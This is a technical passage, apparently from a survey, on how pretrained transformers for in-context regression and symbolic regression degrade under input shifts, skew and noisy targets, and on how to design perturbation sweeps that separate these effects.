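Varying the input distribution during pretraining helps a single layer of linear attention, but it cannot eliminate the degradation. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett studied inputs whose variances are redrawn for each problem from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long prompts, the best fixed multiplier for such a model is 1/3, compared with 1 for a model pretrained on variance 1. The multiplier is small because high-variance problems, where overshooting is worst, dominate the squared error.

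The expected errors follow directly. The table gives them relative to always predicting zero, with unlimited noise-free examples.

| Variance in pretraining | Error when the variance is 1 | Error when the variance is exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Pretraining on varied problems reduces the error on such problems ninefold, but the model no longer solves the old ones perfectly. A third of the error on the varied problems remains. A single linear layer cannot adjust its multiplier to the data, and no fixed multiplier suits every variance.

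Full transformers can adapt more to a changed distribution. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained models of the GPT-2 family on linear functions of 20 variables, some with a fixed covariance and some with random ones. The models trained on a fixed covariance worked on random covariances of the usual size but failed when all the variances were four or nine times larger. Those trained on random covariances did better at both larger scales but still performed worse than least squares when the variances were nine times larger.

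The models' errors also jumped when a prompt contained more examples than any prompt in pretraining. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, suspected that the positional encodings built into the GPT-2 software caused this. They trained models on at most 44 examples and tested them on up to 100. Performance dropped sharply beyond 44 examples with positional encodings but stayed close to the best possible without them. If a sampling sweep also changes the number of points, errors caused by the positional encodings could therefore be mistaken for effects of the sampling.

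Liu and colleagues also tested whether varied pretraining helps a transformer handle inputs with unfamiliar covariances. The model predicts both an output and its uncertainty for functions of eight variables. In pretraining, they drew each variable's variance uniformly between 0 and 2 for every problem. They then tested the model in four new settings. The first set every variance to 4. Two others let the variances fall from 8 in the first variable to 1 or 0.125 in the last. The fourth rotated falling variances so that the variables became correlated. They report that varied pretraining made the model more robust in these settings. This is stronger evidence of robustness than success on new draws from the pretraining distribution.

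### The cost in depth

Bordelon and colleagues explain that a linear-attention model must give up a shortcut to gain this robustness. If the covariance is the same in every pretraining problem, the model can store its inverse in the weights and solve a new problem in one layer, given enough examples. The shortcut becomes inaccurate if the covariance changes. Suppose the two variances were always 1.9 and 0.1 in pretraining and are then swapped. The total variance is the same as before, but a one-layer model's estimate of the first weight is now about a twentieth of the true value, and its estimate of the second is 19 times the true value.

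If the covariance is randomly rotated from one pretraining problem to the next, the model cannot store a single inverse that fits every problem. Bordelon and colleagues prove that it then learns ordinary gradient descent, with the same step size in every direction. This works for any rotation but takes more layers. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 1, each layer removes only a tenth of the error in each weight, so ten layers still leave about 12% of the squared error. For inputs whose variances fall off as a power law, the remaining error falls as a power of the depth. More pretraining variety may therefore bring little benefit without more layers.

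### When robustness can be proved

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, reach a more favorable result. They treat pretraining as drawing tasks from a distribution π and testing as drawing them from another distribution μ. For outputs whose expected value never exceeds R in size, the expected squared error beyond unavoidable noise is at most

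4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2B.

E is the gap in pretraining error between the transformer and the ideal predictor for π. B is the ideal predictor's error on the test tasks, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how heavily μ weights tasks that are rare under π. Only the first term depends on χ², and a larger transformer with more pretraining data can make that term as small as desired. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for the families of smooth functions they study, the ideal predictor learns each task at the best possible rate.

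The bound depends on how well pretraining covers the test tasks. If the test tasks are all of one kind that made up 1% of pretraining, χ² + 1 is 100 and the first term is 10 times larger than without a shift. A hundredfold reduction in E would offset this. If that kind of task never occurred in pretraining, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

This is consistent with the failures of linear attention. Pretraining on one fixed covariance leaves out all others. Pretraining on varied covariances includes them, but a single linear layer still cannot come close to the ideal predictor, so E stays large. The guarantee requires both pretraining that covers the test cases and a model with enough capacity to use that coverage. Ma and colleagues' detailed results concern changes in the functions, with the input distribution held fixed, so they do not directly show that a transformer will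 tolerate skewed inputs.

### Variety of functions

Giving more weight to rare cases also has a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares light-tailed pretraining distributions with heavy-tailed ones, which produce extreme values more often. "Tails" here refers to the distribution of functions, for example the weights of a linear function, not the distribution of inputs.

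Their bound on how well an ideal predictor identifies a new function from T examples has a leading term proportional to log(1/π(θ*))/T, where π(θ*) is the pretraining density at the true function. For a single weight with variance 1 in pretraining and a true value of 10, the logarithm is about 51 under a normal distribution but only 9.7 under a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. At a true value of 2, it is lower for the normal distribution (2.9) than for the Student distribution (3.7). Heavy tails therefore help with very unusual functions but hurt with moderately unusual ones.

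Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with a fresh function at every step. Lighter-tailed pretraining distributions gave lower errors on test functions near the center of the pretraining distribution, and heavier-tailed ones gave lower errors far from it. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when pretraining reused a small number of functions, as their theory predicts, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution represents it poorly.

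More diverse pretraining tasks can also raise the test error. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact error of a linear-attention model when the covariance of the task weights differs between pretraining and testing. Whether diversity raises or lowers the error depends on how well the two covariances align. The paper's measure of alignment also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers.

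Voigt and colleagues conclude from experiments with their own transformers that larger or more diverse pretraining datasets are unlikely to solve the generalization problem in symbolic regression. Their evidence is weaker for changes in sampling. Their raw-input version had its steepest losses on data outside its domain. Varied sampling within a domain does not cover points outside it, so these losses do not show that it fails to protect against skew within the domain. A fairer test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on uniform points and one on varied clusters, and run the mirrored sweep on both.

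## Noisy targets

Noise adds a random error to each output, whereas scaling, shifting and resampling change the inputs and keep the outputs exact. Voigt and colleagues draw these errors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Errors of +0.4 and −0.4 are equally likely, so reversing the sign of the noise produces the same kind of dataset. The sweep therefore starts at its null point, ε = 0, and only increases ε.

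Noise also removes information. Exact points on y = x² rule out any rival formula that deviates from them at all. With noisy points, a rival whose typical deviation from the truth is d stands out clearly only if

√n · d / σ

is above about 3, where n is the number of points. With 100 points, d has to exceed 0.3σ. No method can reliably reject formulas closer to the truth than that, so even an ideal method recovers less as σ grows. Scaling the inputs of x² would cost an ideal method nothing, so a drop in recovery there counts against the model. A drop under noise may not.

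### Choosing a unit for the noise

The effect of a given σ depends on the size of a formula's outputs. An error of 0.5 hardly matters when the outputs are in the hundreds, but it is large relative to outputs below 1. *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* (2019) added errors with σ = 0.5 to every problem and found that all the methods did worse but kept their relative order.

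Voigt and colleagues tie the noise to the size of the outputs instead:

σ = ε · RMS(y), where RMS(y) = √(mean of y²).

SRBench uses the same convention, with ε set to 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The weakness of this unit is that the mean of y² is the variance of y plus the square of its mean. Only the variance reflects how the outputs change with the inputs, so

signal variance / noise variance = Var(y) / (ε² · (Var(y) + mean(y)²)).

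A larger mean adds noise but no signal. At ε = 0.1, temperatures spread evenly from 20 to 30 °C receive errors of about 2.5 degrees, while the same temperatures in kelvin receive errors of about 30 degrees.

Shifting the inputs of x² has a similar effect because it raises the mean of the outputs faster than their spread. The table uses ε = 0.1 and an interval of width 10. "Curvature" is the typical deviation of the parabola from its best-fitting straight line. This deviation is 7.45 on every interval of this width.

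| Inputs | Signal variance / noise variance, RMS unit | Noise / curvature, RMS unit | Noise / curvature, standard-deviation unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 44 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 10 | 44 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 to 15 | 22 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 15 to 25 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 95 to 105 | 0.33 | 134 | 7.7 |

The signal variance is 44 times the noise variance on −5 to 5, but only a third of the noise variance on 95 to 105, because the noise standard deviation σ has grown from 1.1 to about 1,000. A tester who combined this shift with nominally the same 10% noise would see recovery collapse and might attribute the collapse to the shift instead of the larger noise.

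The RMS unit suits some instruments, such as sensors that err by a fixed percentage of each reading, because their errors are much larger at 10,000 than at 10. But a sweep meant to separate the effect of noise from that of shifting needs a unit that does not depend on the mean.

The standard deviation of y is a better default noise scale. With σ = ε · SD(y), the signal variance is always 1/ε² times the noise variance, or 100 times at ε = 0.1. Adding a constant to the outputs does not change σ, which suits a recovery test that ignores added constants.

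This unit still does not make problems equally hard. On 95 to 105, where x² is nearly straight, the noise is 7.7 times as large as the curvature. By the rule above, telling the parabola from a line takes about 540 points, compared with about 163,000 under the RMS unit. A tester can show these differences in difficulty by reporting the noise relative to the curvature as well as ε.

A single number also cannot describe how much noise a dataset contains when its formula has a few very large outputs. For exp(x) on −10 to 10, the standard deviation of the outputs is about 3,300, so 10% noise has a σ of about 330. This σ exceeds the output itself for every input below 5.8, which is 79% of the points.

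### The noise sweep on x²

In the sweep by Voigt and colleagues, even minimal noise made nearly all the pretrained models fail on y = x². Only SymFormer showed some resilience, and its results were erratic, which may be partly due to chance. With 50 trials at each noise magnitude and a true recovery rate of 50%, the measured rate is typically off by 7 percentage points, and the difference between the measured rates at two neighboring magnitudes is typically off by 10.

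Lost information cannot explain failures at small ε. On NeSymReS's domain, ε = 0.01 adds errors of about 0.45 to outputs that range from 0 to 100. A straight line misses these outputs by about 30 on average, and the parabola would be obvious in a plot of the points.

Inexact constants are a more plausible cause. An optimizer that fits constants to noisy data returns 1.001 where it would have returned 1 on clean data. The recovery test allows errors in only some constants, so whether an error prevents recovery depends on the constant's position in the expression. The table shows the typical errors for 100 points on −10 to 10 at ε = 0.01.

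| Form proposed by the model | Typical result after fitting | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| c·x² | 1.001x² | yes |
| x² + c | x² + 0.045 | yes |
| c₁x² + c₂ | 1.0015x² − 0.067 | no |
| (x + c)² | (x + 0.004)² | no |

On clean data, all four forms reduce to x² apart from rounding. With noise, the last two fail even though their curves are almost identical to the true one. If a model routinely adds an unnecessary constant, its recovery rate could therefore fall from 100% to zero at a very small ε.

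The way a program chooses among its candidates can make this worse. On clean data, c·x² and c₁x² + c₂ both fit perfectly, so NeSymReS's tiny length penalty makes it choose the shorter one. On noisy data, each superfluous constant fits a little of the noise and lowers the sum of squared errors by about σ² on average. The penalty is too small to offset that, so NeSymReS chooses the longer formula, and it could do so even if its network still ranked c·x² first.

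A standard remedy is to make the penalty grow with the noise. Under the Bayesian information criterion, for instance, an extra constant has to lower the sum of squared errors by about σ² · log n, or 4.6σ² with 100 points. Otte and colleagues select RASR's formula by R² minus a penalty for each node, and set the penalty by cross-validation.

The published sweep records only the final answer, so readers cannot tell the network's errors from errors in fitting and selection. A tester could distinguish them by also counting how often c·x² or x² appears among the candidates.

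Constants are unlikely to explain all of the lost recovery, and some of it probably comes from the networks themselves. Voigt and colleagues also ran the sweep on the two versions of their own transformer, whose pretraining formulas had at most one constant. A model that follows this pattern can't return c₁x² + c₂. It can still misplace its one constant, as in (x + c)², but it has fewer ways to spoil a correct answer. Both versions nonetheless lost much of their recovery at small noise levels.

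### Search and pretrained programs on noisy benchmarks

On SRBench, Voigt and colleagues measured exact recovery at several noise levels, averaging over ten runs. PySR ranked first and their own best transformer second. The transformer's second place is hard to reconcile with the sweep on x², where their transformers were highly sensitive to noise. However, a model can rank high overall even if its recovery drops steeply with noise, because the ranking also includes the noise-free runs.

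Otte and colleagues report results on two parts of SRBench. The Feynman set has 116 physics formulas with 100,000 data points each, and the Strogatz set has 14 formulas from differential equations with 400 points each. The table shows the percentage of runs in which R² on test data exceeded 0.999. Flash-ANSR is a pretrained transformer, Operon is a genetic program, and AI Feynman is a search program that uses properties common in physics formulas, such as symmetry.

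| Program | Problems | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | Strogatz | 99.3 | 65.0 |
| Operon | Strogatz | 86.4 | 5.0 |
| RASR | Feynman | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| Flash-ANSR | Feynman | 89.5 | 70.5 |
| AI Feynman | Feynman | 73.2 | 9.9 |

The test outputs in these runs must have been noise-free, because even the true formula could not have scored much above 0.99 on outputs with 10% noise. The scores therefore measure how closely each formula, fitted to noisy points, matches the true curve.

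Two search programs lost almost all their successes, while two pretrained models kept most of theirs on the Feynman set. These results contradict Voigt and colleagues' view that search programs are inherently robust. On the Strogatz set at 10% noise, Flash-ANSR still solved 41.4% of the problems, and GP-GOMEA, another genetic program, solved 32.1%. RASR's two-point lead over Flash-ANSR on the noisy Feynman problems is too small to rank them.

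Inexact constants probably account for some of the losses on the Strogatz set. Fitting p constants to n noisy points adds an expected squared error of about pσ²/n. With 300 points for fitting and σ at 10% of the target's standard deviation, 30 constants add as much error as the 0.999 threshold allows, so a long formula can fail even if its form is right. Without noise, Operon's formulas for these problems were about three times as long as RASR's.

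By the same calculation, errors in the constants are negligible with 75,000 points for fitting, so they can't explain AI Feynman's collapse. The program must have failed to find a suitable form. As the noise increased, Operon's formulas for the Feynman problems grew from 70 to 89 nodes while RASR's stayed at 34, so Operon was evidently using the extra nodes to fit noise.

Real measurements can be so noisy that the true law fits them poorly. The current SRBench includes Hubble's 1929 data on the distances and velocities of galaxies (32 rows) and data on the Tully–Fisher relation between a galaxy's brightness and its rotation (18 rows). Otte and colleagues note that in both cases the accepted law has a negative R² on held-out data, so it predicts worse than a constant equal to the average. A program that selects formulas by fit is therefore unlikely to return such a law.

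### Training on noise

It is unclear whether the early models were pretrained with noise, and only the original training code could settle this. Voigt and colleagues report that NeSymReS, E2E and SymFormer were all trained with small amounts of Gaussian noise, typically of size 0.1 at most, but Otte and colleagues state that the targets for NeSymReS and E2E were computed without noise.

Even noise of 0.1 would have been very little. If 0.1 is a standard deviation in the units of y, it corresponds to ε = 0.002 for x² on NeSymReS's domain and ε = 0.009 on SymFormer's, where the outputs are smaller. This difference may help to explain why SymFormer performed somewhat better in the sweep.

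Otte and colleagues trained RASR (October 2026) on much more varied noise. They left 40% of the synthetic datasets clean and, for the rest, drew the noise level from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.08 standard deviations of y. About 17% of all datasets therefore had noise above 0.1 standard deviations, and a few had far more.

Half of the noisy datasets had Gaussian errors, whose size could vary with the inputs. The other half imitated the effect of an unmeasured variable. For example, a chemist might record temperature and yield but not humidity. If humid days also tend to be hot, the errors in yield depend on temperature, and averaging over more data does not remove them. The formula that generated the data then no longer gives the best prediction of yield at a given temperature. Training on such cases prepares a model for real tables, but it also weakens the link between predicting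 well and recovering the formula.

RASR has the strongest results under noise of any pretrained model described here, but how much its noisy pretraining contributed is unknown because Otte and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical model trained on clean targets.

*Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, also from October 2026, added noise in a second stage of training. For half of the formulas, the generator drew a noise level between 0 and 0.1 in the RMS unit. The other half stayed clean so that the model would not get worse on exact data. The table shows the share of 99 physics formulas solved. A formula counts as solved if R² is at least 0.99 on noise-free test points 128 range-widths away from the problem data.

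| Program | Time per formula | No noise | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-formula transformer | 11 seconds | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| PySR, 1-minute budget | 1.3 minutes | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| PySR, 30-minute budget | 14 minutes | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The transformer's solution rate did not drop at ε = 0.01, while the rates for both versions of PySR did. AI Feynman fell from 0.69 to 0.33 at the same noise level. On a second set of 111 formulas, the transformer's rate did fall, from 0.45 without noise to 0.39 at ε = 0.01 and 0.12 at ε = 0.1.

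The drop at ε = 0.1 looks like a failure to find the right formulas, but the scoring probably causes part of it. Take a law of the form y = cx. After fitting c to n points, its typical relative error is ε/√n. With the 40,000 points used here, that is 0.05% at ε = 0.1. If the relative error in c is δ, then at a distance of k range-widths

R² ≈ 1 − 12k²δ².

The squared error grows with the square of the distance, while the spread of the outputs within the test interval stays the same. At k = 128, the correct formula reaches 0.99 only if c is accurate to about 0.023%. Only about a third of runs reach this accuracy at ε = 0.1, but almost all do at ε = 0.01. A law with no constant to fit, such as F = qE, does not have this problem.

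Scoring closer to the original range accepts formulas with the wrong form. TPSR, using E2E's weights, solved 0.90 of the 99 formulas within that range at ε = 0.1, the highest share of any method, but less than 0.05 at 128 range-widths. Without noise, its share at that distance was 0.38, so the formulas it returned for noisy data were accurate within the range but not far outside it. Scoring far away also rejects formulas that have the right form but slightly wrong constants, so neither distance cleanly measures recovery under noise.

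The paper attributes the transformer's robustness to its training on noise. This explanation is reasonable, but the published comparisons do not include the same model before the second training stage. Fitting a constant to 40,000 points also helps, because it averages out most of the noise.

### In-context regression with noisy examples

A model that predicts numbers can degrade more gradually, because a small prediction error does not turn a success into a failure. In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested this on their transformer for linear functions of 20 variables, which they had trained only on exact outputs. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 22% of the size of a typical output, to the outputs of the examples.

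The transformer closely followed least squares except when the number of examples was near 20. It also reproduced double descent, a weakness of least squares in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as examples are added. The peak comes when there are about as many examples as variables, because least squares can then fit every noisy output exactly, but only with weights far from the true ones.

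The best method for noisy data is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. In this setting, with 22 examples, least squares has the same expected error as always predicting zero, while ridge regression has about 16% of that error. With 40 examples, the figures are 5.3% for least squares and 4.6% for ridge regression.

Garg and colleagues point out that a model trained on noiseless data could not be expected to learn the penalty. Least squares is already optimal on such data. The transformer's weakness under noise therefore comes from its pretraining distribution. This weakness is much milder than the collapse of the symbolic models on x².

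*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (November 2025) analyzes a simplified transformer when the noise differs from that in pretraining. The model is set up to match the best possible predictor at a noise level of σ = 0.1. When it had as many examples as variables, it fell further behind the best predictor as the test noise grew, but the gap shrank with more examples.

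One adjustment closed the gap without retraining. Attention divides its scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into weights. In this model, a higher temperature shrinks the predictions, much as the penalty in ridge regression does. If only the noise has changed since pretraining, the best temperature is proportional to

1 + (d + σ²)/l,

where d is the number of variables and l is the length of the prompt. With 50 variables and a length of 50, raising σ from 0.1 to 5 raises the best temperature by 25%. With a length of 500, it raises it by only 4.5%, because the examples themselves average out more of the noise.

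Using the formula requires knowing how noisy the data are. The paper also offers a rule based on the attention scores. It reports tests of temperature changes on the language model Llama2-7B, using science questions with wrong answers among the examples. Adjusting the temperature improved the model's accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. Nobody has shown that the same adjustment helps a model that returns formulas.

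### Mislabeled rows in tabular models

In classification, noisy targets are wrong labels. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested their effect on TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN reads labeled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. The test tables had 6,000 rows, two classes and 16 columns, of which only two were informative. Hu and Ghelichi flipped up to 35% of the labels at random and found no decline in ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

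The result is less surprising than it sounds because randomly flipping 35% of the labels doesn't change the correct ranking of the rows. If the true probability of a positive label is P, flipping changes it to 0.35 + 0.3P, which still increases with P. An ideal method therefore needs only enough data to find the ranking. Where the classes overlap heavily, each row carries about 9% of its former information, so 6,000 noisy rows provide roughly as much information as 540 clean ones. That may well be enough when only two columns matter.

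ROC-AUC also misses errors in the predicted probabilities, which matter to many users. A model that faithfully learned the noisy labels would give a row with a true probability of 95% a probability of only 63.5%, but it could still rank the rows perfectly. A bank that lends only above a fixed probability of repayment would then turn away good customers, even though the ROC-AUC had not changed.

As with the symbolic benchmarks, the score must be computed on clean test labels. If the classes were balanced and 35% of the test labels were wrong too, a model with a true ROC-AUC of 0.97 would score only about 0.64.

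Hu and Ghelichi also found that TabPFN's attention stayed mostly on the two informative columns at every noise level. They hypothesize that the model learned to detect consistent relationships during pretraining on varied synthetic tables. They tested no other classifier on the mislabeled tables, so a simpler method might have done as well. The label errors in their tables were independent of the inputs, but mistakes in real records tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases, and such errors can change the ranking.

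## Designing a sweep that separates the effects

The published sweeps on y = x² change several properties at once. A shift moves points out of the pretraining domain and also makes the curve look straighter. A skew crowds the points and moves their mean, and noise scaled to the RMS of the outputs grows whenever the outputs do. To find which change degrades a model's predictions, a tester has to vary these properties separately where possible and measure the side effects that remain.

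Computer vision has used such tests for longer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of labeled photographs. Each kind is applied by itself at five levels of severity, which gives 75 test conditions. Many later benchmarks kept this layout, and several of their difficulties also arise with formulas.

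### Preparing the data

For each trial, the tester draws and saves one set of base points (say, 100), one standard normal error for each point, and one random seed for the model. Code then builds every perturbed dataset from these saved values. The base points should follow the model's own sampling rule, such as log-uniform for TF4SR, because otherwise the baseline data would already be perturbed.

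The tester next verifies each perturbation's null point, the magnitude that should change nothing. This means applying the perturbation at that magnitude, comparing the resulting dataset with the saved one number by number, and checking that the model returns the same formula for both. The check takes minutes and would catch a rule like the printed scaling formula, which sets every input to zero at ε = 0. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a null point in its definition of every image edit, a setting that returns the original image.

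Undisturbed inputs have to go through the same processing as disturbed ones, apart from the disturbance itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted photographs as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage. The fairest control would be undisturbed photographs saved the same way.

Every magnitude then uses the same trials. With 50 fresh datasets at each of two magnitudes, a measured drop from 60% to 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If both magnitudes use the same 50 datasets, changing only the perturbation, and 5 datasets go from success to failure while none go the other way, the standard error is about 4 points. Each trial still needs its own base points, which stay the same across magnitudes. In their grid test on x(x + 1), Voigt and colleagues transformed the same 100 evenly spaced points in all 20 runs,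 so a peculiarity of that arrangement could affect the whole map.

The tester should also state whether the code re-evaluates the targets or keeps them, because kept targets call for a different answer key. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in vision. Its benchmark, COCO-Degradation, is a successor to ImageNet-C for programs that locate objects in photographs, and includes an elastic transform that distorts the image but leaves the objects' reference positions unchanged. A program that locates a displaced object perfectly can therefore lose points, and the score mixes damage to the image with errors in the answer key.

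Changing one property while holding the others fixed can be difficult. The power-law skew keeps the range fixed but changes the mean and standard deviation. To test the crowding by itself, the tester can skew the points, then shift and rescale them to match the mean and standard deviation of the base points. This moves the ends of the range. For base points from −10 to 10 and a skew of ε = 1, the matched inputs can reach about −21, far outside NeSymReS's domain. Base points from −4 to 4 avoid this, because the matched inputs then run from about −8.3 to 3.0. Such narrow ranges are ordinary for NeSymReS, but for SymFormer a narrow base range would itself be a perturbation.

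Both versions are worth running. If recovery falls when the range is fixed but not when the mean and spread are fixed, the likely cause is the change in mean or spread, not the crowding.

### A shared axis

ε has a different unit in each rule, so equal values of ε do not mean equally strong perturbations. At ε = 0.1, the shift moves the inputs by 10% of the domain's width, the logarithmic scaling rule enlarges them by 26%, the skew lowers an exponent from 1 to 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the outputs' RMS. Four curves over the same interval of ε therefore cannot show which perturbation a model tolerates best.

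The severity levels of vision benchmarks have the same defect. Becker and colleagues measured how much each ImageNet-C level changes the pixels, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower value means a larger change. Pixelation at level 5, the most severe, changes the pixels less (23.5 decibels) than Gaussian noise at level 1, the mildest (22.3 decibels). For the elastic transform, levels 1 and 2 change the image more than levels 3 to 5.

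A corruption that changes the input only slightly can still make the task much harder. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, reports that mild glass blur, an imitation of frosted glass, lowered scores on one set of questions by an average of 8.1 points, more than most corruptions did at high severity. Yet Becker and colleagues found that the mildest glass blur in ImageNet-C changes the pixels slightly less than the mildest Gaussian noise.

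For a pretrained formula model, a more relevant measure is the share of points outside the pretraining domain. Suppose the base points evenly fill that domain, which has width W. A shift by εW moves the points within εW of one end outside, so the share outside is ε, up to a maximum of 1. Scaling up by c about the center spreads the points over a width of cW, and only W of that is inside the domain, so the share outside is 1 − 1/c. Scaling down, skew and target noise move no points outside.

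| Share outside | Shift ε | Scaling up, c | Matching scaling down, 1/c (none outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |

If recovery fell only because inputs left the domain, the profiles for shifting and scaling up would coincide on this axis. If recovery falls faster under shifts, something else must contribute, such as the off-center mean. Any recovery lost under scaling down, skew or noise also needs another explanation, and those profiles should keep their own units.

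The simple formulas hold only for evenly spread points and one variable. In other cases, the tester can count the points directly. With three variables, each shifted by ε = 0.1, the share of points with at least one value outside the range is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This share is 100% at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, so using it as the axis hides the difference between them, although x² looks much straighter at ε = 10. The axis also doesn't suit E2E, because its network receives the same standardized inputs after any shift or scaling.

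The table can also supply the magnitudes for a sweep, with four on each side of the null point. Liu and colleagues found that five equally spaced settings were nearly enough to measure how far JPEG compression can move a vision model's internal representation of an image, while random selection required at least 20. But their measure depends on the most extreme results, which equal spacing captures because it includes both ends of the range. A peak in recovery can fall entirely between two of five equally spaced magnitudes, so a recovery sweep needs more magnitudes near the null point.

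### Perturbations in combination

Sweeping one perturbation at a time can make a combination look worse than it is. Suppose NeSymReS receives inputs from −10 to 10. Shifting them by one domain width moves them outside the domain, to between 10 and 30, so the separate sweeps would suggest that any combination with this shift fails. But shifting the inputs and then dividing them by 3 puts them between 3.3 and 10, which is an ordinary input range for NeSymReS. Dividing before shifting puts them between 16.7 and 23.3, so the tester must also state the order.

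Other combinations do more damage than the separate sweeps suggest. For example, when noise is scaled by the RMS of the data, a shift that raises the RMS also raises the noise. Fixing σ at its value for the undisturbed data removes this interaction but not any that come from the model.

The smallest design that can detect an interaction between two perturbations has four settings: neither, each one alone, and both. The recovery rates in this example are invented.

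| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Shift | 0.60 | 0.35 |

By subtraction, noise costs 0.30 without the shift and 0.25 with it, so the interaction is

0.35 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.90 = +0.05.

By division, noise leaves 67% of the recovery without the shift but only 58% with it, so the interaction is

(0.35 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.60) = 0.875,

where 1 would mean no interaction. The same four numbers make the combination look slightly milder than expected by subtraction and slightly worse by division. Division is the natural choice if each perturbation independently destroys a fixed share of the successes. Whichever the tester prefers, the choice should come before the results.

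Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, use a version of the division rule for image and text classifiers. If a model is right on 90% of inputs under one perturbation and 80% under another, they expect it to be right on 72% under both, provided the perturbations act independently. This assumes the model makes no errors on undisturbed data. NeSymReS recovers only 62% of the benchmark formulas within its size limit, even on data from its whole domain. If two perturbations had no effect, multiplying the rates would give 0.62 × 0.62, or 38%, instead of the correct 62%. Dividing the product by the undisturbed rate corrects this.

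Arif and colleagues check for independence with a chi-squared test that compares the observed and predicted rates for pairs. The test assumes that the predictions are exact and the runs are unrelated. Neither assumption holds when a sweep estimates the single effects from the same base points, so resampling whole trials and recomputing the interaction each time is safer.

Each perturbation should be sized so that, on its own, it leaves perhaps half to three quarters of the undisturbed recovery. If a shift alone cuts recovery to 5%, adding noise can barely lower it further, and we can learn little from the four rates about how the two combine.

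Larger designs quickly require many more runs. Three perturbations with five levels each, plus the null point, have 216 combinations: the undisturbed data, 15 single perturbations, 75 pairs and 125 triples. If the order of application matters, the total is 916. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) ran all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations on image, language and code models, looking for settings where no alternative did more harm to the model while changing the inputs less. For images, 27 settings met this standard under one measure of similarity, and 18 of them combined at least two perturbations, so a benchmark that applies one perturbation at a time, as ImageNet-C does, would miss those 18.

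The same counts also favor simple designs. Of the 27 settings, 9 came from the 20 single perturbations, 12 from the 150 pairs, and only 2 from the 625 combinations of all four. Under a second measure of similarity, the 500 triples supplied the most settings (14), but singles and pairs still supplied more per setting tested.

Tests of one and two perturbations can also help predict the effects of larger combinations. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest on such tests and used it to estimate results for three and four perturbations. The error in the aggregate score was below 7%, with 60–80% fewer model runs. But an aggregate can hide larger errors on individual combinations, and recovery rates that collapse abruptly may be harder to predict than classification accuracy.

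For formulas, a reasonable compromise is to sweep each perturbation fully and test each pair at one joint setting. Shifting and scaling can cancel each other out, so it is worth running a full grid of the two on one or two functions.

### Choosing the test functions

The function x² is useful because it allows a new sweep to be compared with the published ones. But a wrong input scale can go undetected with x². The function also keeps its shape under scaling, so a sweep on x² alone cannot show what happens to functions that change shape. The other functions in the table behave differently.

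| Function | Scaling up | Shifting |
|---|---|---|
| x² | same shape | looks straighter |
| (x + 1)² | the 1 matters less | looks straighter |
| sin x | more periods | same waves, new phase |
| x/(x² + 1) | most points on the flat tails | one tail only, after a large shift |

The function sin x gives a clean test of shifting, just as x² gives a clean test of scaling. Moving the inputs by exactly 2π leaves the recomputed outputs unchanged, so the shift removes no information. On NeSymReS's domain, 2π is a shift of ε = 0.31, which pushes 31% of evenly spread points outside that domain. If the model recovers sin x before this shift but not after it, the new location of the inputs must be the cause.

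The effect of scaling is harder to isolate when the target is a sine. Scaling 100 evenly spaced points from −10 to 10 by a factor of 16 puts neighboring points more than half a period apart. A slightly slower sine then also passes through all of them, so no method could choose between the two sines by fit alone. Randomly placed points avoid this exact ambiguity.

The denominator of x/(x² + 1) never reaches zero, which keeps a few enormous outputs from dominating the data. The curve's bends lie between about −3 and 3. When points are spread evenly from −10 to 10, 30% of them fall in that range, but multiplying the inputs by 10 leaves only 3% there.

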